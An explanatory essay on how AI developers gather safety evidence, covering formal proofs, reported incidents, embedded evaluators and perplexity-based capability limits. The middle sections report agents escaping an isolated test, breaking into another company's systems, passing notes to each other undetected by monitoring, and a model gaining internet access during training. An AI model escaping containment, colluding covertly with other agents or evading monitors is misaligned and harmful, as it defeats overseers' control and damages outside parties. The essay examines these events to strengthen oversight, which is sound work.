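A proof can cover every input at once, which no number of tests can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers aim for safety guarantees based on such proofs. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof might establish that harm is impossible, or only that its probability stays below some limit.

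Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient a drug. Each hour the patient's body removes half of the drug in the blood, and the pump then adds a dose. Let c be the amount in the blood, in milligrams, and d the dose:

c(next hour) = 0.5 × c + d

The specification is that c must never exceed 20, and a simple device limits every dose to 10. If c is at most 20 now, then in an hour it is at most 0.5 × 20 + 10, which is 20. A patient who starts with no drug in the blood therefore never goes above 20. This holds whatever doses the AI system chooses, so nobody has to test the system or understand how it works.

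Now suppose the patient has weak kidneys and removes only a fifth of the drug each hour. If the pump gives the full dose every time, the amount climbs towards 50 milligrams, two and a half times the limit. The theorem is still true, but it assumes a patient who clears the drug faster. Doctors can learn how fast real patients clear the drug only by measuring it, and they chose the limit of 20 by weighing the drug's benefits against its side effects. Relying on the proof therefore requires evidence about the world model instead of the AI system, and a value judgement about what the specification should allow.

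CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that its core translates correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated code. They found errors in all of them, but CompCert's were outside the proved core. One arose because the formal description of the processor's instructions, which the proof assumed was correct, left out a limit on the size of a number. After repairs, testing that used about six years of computer time found no wrong translations. The proof made CompCert far more reliable than the other compilers.

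Since the 2024 proposal, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme to develop the necessary tools. The approach still looks a long way off for a general chatbot, because nobody has a mathematical model of how advice affects the people who read it, or a precise specification of "does not manipulate anyone". Proof is more promising for the simpler software around a model. A developer might prove that a sandbox never passes on a message, provided the hardware works as described. Such a proof would support the second link in the safety case much better than a thousand practice attacks.

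### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of their cyber capabilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

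OpenAI had designed the test to measure what the agents could do, but the incident provided evidence on other questions, such as whether the isolation would hold, how large groups of agents would behave, and whether OpenAI would notice. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, that its monitoring failed to flag what was happening, and that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. Before the incident, a critic of OpenAI's safety case might have suggested any of these failures, but the suggestion would have been easy to dismiss.

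Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument against testing only just before release, but a weaker one against testing in general, since OpenAI could have attacked its own sandbox earlier. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack the sandbox continuously. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for unintended communication between agents. An incident can expose a danger that nobody had listed, and testers can then measure how common it is in later models.

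But one repair doesn't show that the next danger is under control. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a different gap. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can halt the output of its research systems within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI can measure that delay, but whether it is short enough depends on what agents can do in that time and how long it takes somebody to notice a problem.

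Reported incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents occur. Only incidents that someone notices get counted, so a company with better monitoring may report more of them than a careless one. The count also depends on the definition. In a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands, a figure that includes attempts to get past safeguards. Mowshowitz wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give earlier warning, but it would also greatly increase the count even if the models stayed the same. Estimating a rate also requires knowing the number of runs, since 80 incidents in 100,000 runs would be far more worrying than 80 in 100 million.

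The records of an incident can be hard to interpret too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

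The largest drawback is that the evidence comes after the damage. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in protest and wrote that the company's habit of learning from releases "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Optimists such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu see the same habit as a strength because developers find and fix faults. Both descriptions fit the July incident, which harmed another company but taught OpenAI a great deal. Learning this way is tolerable only while the failures are small enough to recover from.

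### Access is not evidence

After the summer's incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its own employees. These evaluators could check whether the company's monitors cover all its agents and whether anyone reads the alerts, which outsiders can't learn from ordinary tests, where they only send questions to a finished model.

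A pilot in March 2026 had already shown that this approach can work. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend going much further, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the board.

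The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning. An evaluator with full access to a developer has not yet learned anything from it. If she later reports that she found no problem, her report, like any clean test result, means little unless her method was likely to find a problem if there was one. Access can raise that likelihood but doesn't guarantee that it is high.

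Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators use their access to publicly try to verify or falsify them. "Our monitors cover every internal agent that uses tools" is a suitable claim because an evaluator can compare the list of agents with the monitoring records, and a single unmonitored agent would refute it. However, a developer may make only the claims it expects evaluators to verify, so evaluators also need the freedom to investigate unexpected findings.

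Evaluators also need independence. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which they depend on the companies they assess. More than a hundred people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out how to make such work credible. No evaluator should have significant other business with the company or accept payment that depends on its findings. Evaluators should keep editorial control of their reports and not lose funding for reaching unwelcome conclusions. The signatories also ask companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

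ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced in November with four organisations. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Several evaluators with different tasks are better than one, but OpenAI chose them, and Apollo had been arguing publicly for this kind of work while preparing to do it.

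Regulators can require outside scrutiny. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes publishing a framework for managing risks, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Rules may also miss what happens inside a company before a model is released, which is when the July incident occurred. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with Californian and EU law in mind. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

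### A limit that outsiders can't yet check

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and before crossing the first, show that they can reliably monitor their models.

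To set the limits, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n words is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Unlike exam-question benchmarks, perplexity has no maximum score that the best models soon reach.

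Perplexity also has serious limitations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A change of harness, like the one that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, needn't affect perplexity. A developer could therefore stay below the limit while its system became much more capable.

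OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. An embedded evaluator could rerun the measurement, so this is one of the easier claims for her to check. But she couldn't determine by measurement how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. OpenAI says that society should decide this, but its proposal doesn't say how anyone would enforce the decision.
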